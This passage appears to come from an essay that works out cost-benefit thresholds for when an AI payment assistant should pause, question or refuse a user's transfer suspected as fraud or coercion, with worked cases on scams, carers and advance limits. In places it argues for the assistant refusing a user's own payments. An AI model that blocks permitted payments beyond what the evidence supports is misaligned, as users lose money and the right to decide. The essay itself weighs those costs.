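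If the user can pay another way, a mistaken refusal does less harm and a correct one brings less benefit. Whether this favours refusing depends on which of the two shrinks more, as the last two rows show. If the user has no other way to pay, both the harm and the benefit stay high. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5921766*, a couple complained that their bank had blocked a £20,000 transfer while they were abroad and that they couldn't get it released until they came home.

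Even a delay can do harm when a payment is urgent. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4970054* concerns a man whose bank blocked his mortgage payment for four days, during which he worried about his credit record. A 30-second pause would have done him almost no harm. If waiting until tomorrow costs £50, the threshold for a one-day delay is about 8%. The assistant should therefore check when a bill is due before it chooses how long to wait.

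Repeated alarms raise C because they annoy users, and lower e because users may stop paying attention, as the experiments with payment apps suggest. If a pause cost £2 and worked one time in 20 by the twentieth false alarm, its threshold would be 2%, about 12 times its starting value. Each false alarm therefore makes the assistant less likely to protect the next real victim.

Average error rates can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose the detector flags 3% of legitimate payments for one user in ten, perhaps people who often send money to family abroad, and 1% for everyone else. If exploitation is equally common in both groups, overall precision is 3.2%, which is high enough to justify a question, but precision within the smaller group is only 1.3%, which is too low. Someone in that group who makes 300 payments a year would face about nine false alarms instead of three. The company would have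 to measure errors separately for each group to notice this, and then drop or reduce the weight of whichever sign causes the extra false alarms.

### Four instructions

**A "safe account" transfer during a call.** The man who wants to move $40,000 could lose 20 times as much as in the basic example. If C, the cost of a mistaken refusal, stayed at about $300, the threshold for refusing would drop to 2.4%, and the assistant could refuse 40 home buyers for each victim it protected. But mistakenly refusing a large payment tends to cost more, since the money might be a deposit on a house. If it costs $2,000, refusing is better than pausing when the chance of a scam is above about 14%.

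If the assistant has heard the caller describe a "safe account", the probability is far higher than that. It should refuse, explain why, and offer to ring the bank on a number already stored in the phone. If it knows only that the man is talking to an unsaved number while paying someone new, the probability might be 5%, and it should ask who gave him the account number.

**A large gift to a grandchild.** A grandfather asks to send his granddaughter £10,000 for a house deposit, to the account where he has sent her birthday money for years. The chance of exploitation might be one in 1,000. Because £10,000 is a lot to lose, that chance justifies a brief pause for him to check the amount, but not questions about his family. Even if he is giving away more than he should, that isn't exploitation.

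The probability changes if the account number arrived an hour ago in a text from "Granny's girl, new phone". The assistant should then suggest that he ring her old number before he pays. If the account is hers but she has recently sent messages pressing him for money or threatening to stop visiting, calling her won't help, but talking to someone at his bank without her in the room might.

**A first cryptocurrency purchase urged by an online friend.** A woman wants to buy £500 of cryptocurrency on a website recommended by a man she met online two months ago. Suppose the probability of a scam is 50%. She trusts him, so a pause might prevent only 2% of losses and a refusal 10%. If refusing a legitimate purchase costs the buyer £50 and only the £500 is at stake, refusing is better than pausing only if the probability of a scam is above about 55%. The assistant should therefore pause and then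 let her go ahead.

That would probably be a mistake, because scammers often keep the first payment small to win her trust. If the scam would eventually cost her £14,900, the threshold falls to about 4%. Even if the assistant had to refuse four payments, at a total cost of £200 to an honest buyer, the threshold would be only 14%. Refusing is therefore justified, but at these odds it would still fail nine times in ten. The assistant would do more good by getting her to talk to her bank or a trusted contact before she buys anywhere else. If she says nobody is helping her, it can point out that her friend's messages suggest someone is.

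**A carer's request made on the user's phone.** Someone types, "Send £300 to Dana for this week's shopping." Dana is the user's carer, and the assistant can't tell which of them is typing. Suppose the chance of exploitation is 5%. A pause wouldn't help, because a dishonest carer could just wait. The pause's effectiveness, e, is therefore zero, which puts the threshold for pausing at 100%, so no degree of suspicion would justify the delay.

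Checking the user's face or PIN is a better step. If the check costs the user and an honest carer £2 in trouble and stops 30% of thefts, it is worthwhile when the chance of theft is above about 2%. Refusing would leave an honest carer out of pocket or the user without food. If refusing costs them £100 and stops half of thefts, it is better than the identity check only when the chance of theft is above 62%. Counting a year of weekly payments doesn't change these thresholds much, because the harm from mistaken refusals would add up too.

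In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our role is to investigate complaints*, a bank blocked payments by a customer called Evan because it feared he was losing large sums to coercion or fraud, but made sure he could still withdraw cash and pay bills. An assistant could similarly let the weekly shopping through up to a normal amount and check anything above it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a £2,000 loss the same weight for everyone, although it can ruin one person and merely annoy another. It also counts no harm from stopping a victim, although victims can feel humiliated too. And it leaves out the burden that monitoring places on every user, even though the probability comes from that monitoring. Pausing the flagged payments brings a net benefit of £23,000 per 100,000 instructions, or 23p each. If users would pay more than 23p per instruction to keep the assistant from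 listening to their calls, the loss of privacy outweighs that benefit.

The numbers used in this calculation will also change. Some firms told Frontier that after they tightened controls on large transfers, scammers got victims to make several smaller ones. An assistant that became strict above £1,000 would soon receive more requests for £900, so its maker would have to keep measuring.

Dignity is harder to include in the calculation. A designer could add £1,000 to C for the insult of being treated as incapable, but a large enough loss would still outweigh it. Many people think an adult's right to decide shouldn't have a price. The retired teacher who knows her online companion is probably lying has made her own choice, and larger savings wouldn't give an assistant better grounds to overrule her. The calculation is best kept for cases where the user may be deceived or under pressure.

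### Limits agreed in advance

A user can settle some of these questions before anyone tries to steal from them. For example, a woman could tell her assistant to wait a day before sending more than £1,000 to anyone new, to ring her sister if she tries to override the wait, and never to question her gifts to her church. If the assistant then delayed a payment, it would be following her instructions.

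Such an agreement also changes the calculation. If the inconvenience and resentment caused by a one-day wait are valued at £50, that figure might fall to £10 if she had chosen the wait, which would lower the threshold from about 8% to 1.6%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a similar term to the medical formula, so that patients can give the harms of a treatment more or less weight than the harms of the disease. If a user minded every interruption three times as much as in the basic example, refusing would be better than pausing only above 60%. People differ that much, so it is better to ask them than to assume an average.

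However, users must give advance consent themselves and understand what they are agreeing to. A son who sets up his mother's phone can agree to anything in her name, and many people accept default settings without reading them. The assistant should therefore ask the user again some weeks later, in plain language and with an example of a payment it would stop. Stricter limits can apply at once, but looser ones should wait a day, as with payment mandates.

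The harder objection is that people change their minds. A limit a user set at 70 may block something she wants at 75, and it isn't obvious why her earlier wish should take priority. This matters little for a one-day wait, because she can still go ahead the next day. But she should be able to lift a permanent ban on large gifts after the waiting period, without giving a reason. If she has developed dementia in the meantime, her earlier instructions are good evidence of what she valued, but someone still has to judge whether she can make the decision now, and an assistant can't do that from her saved settings.
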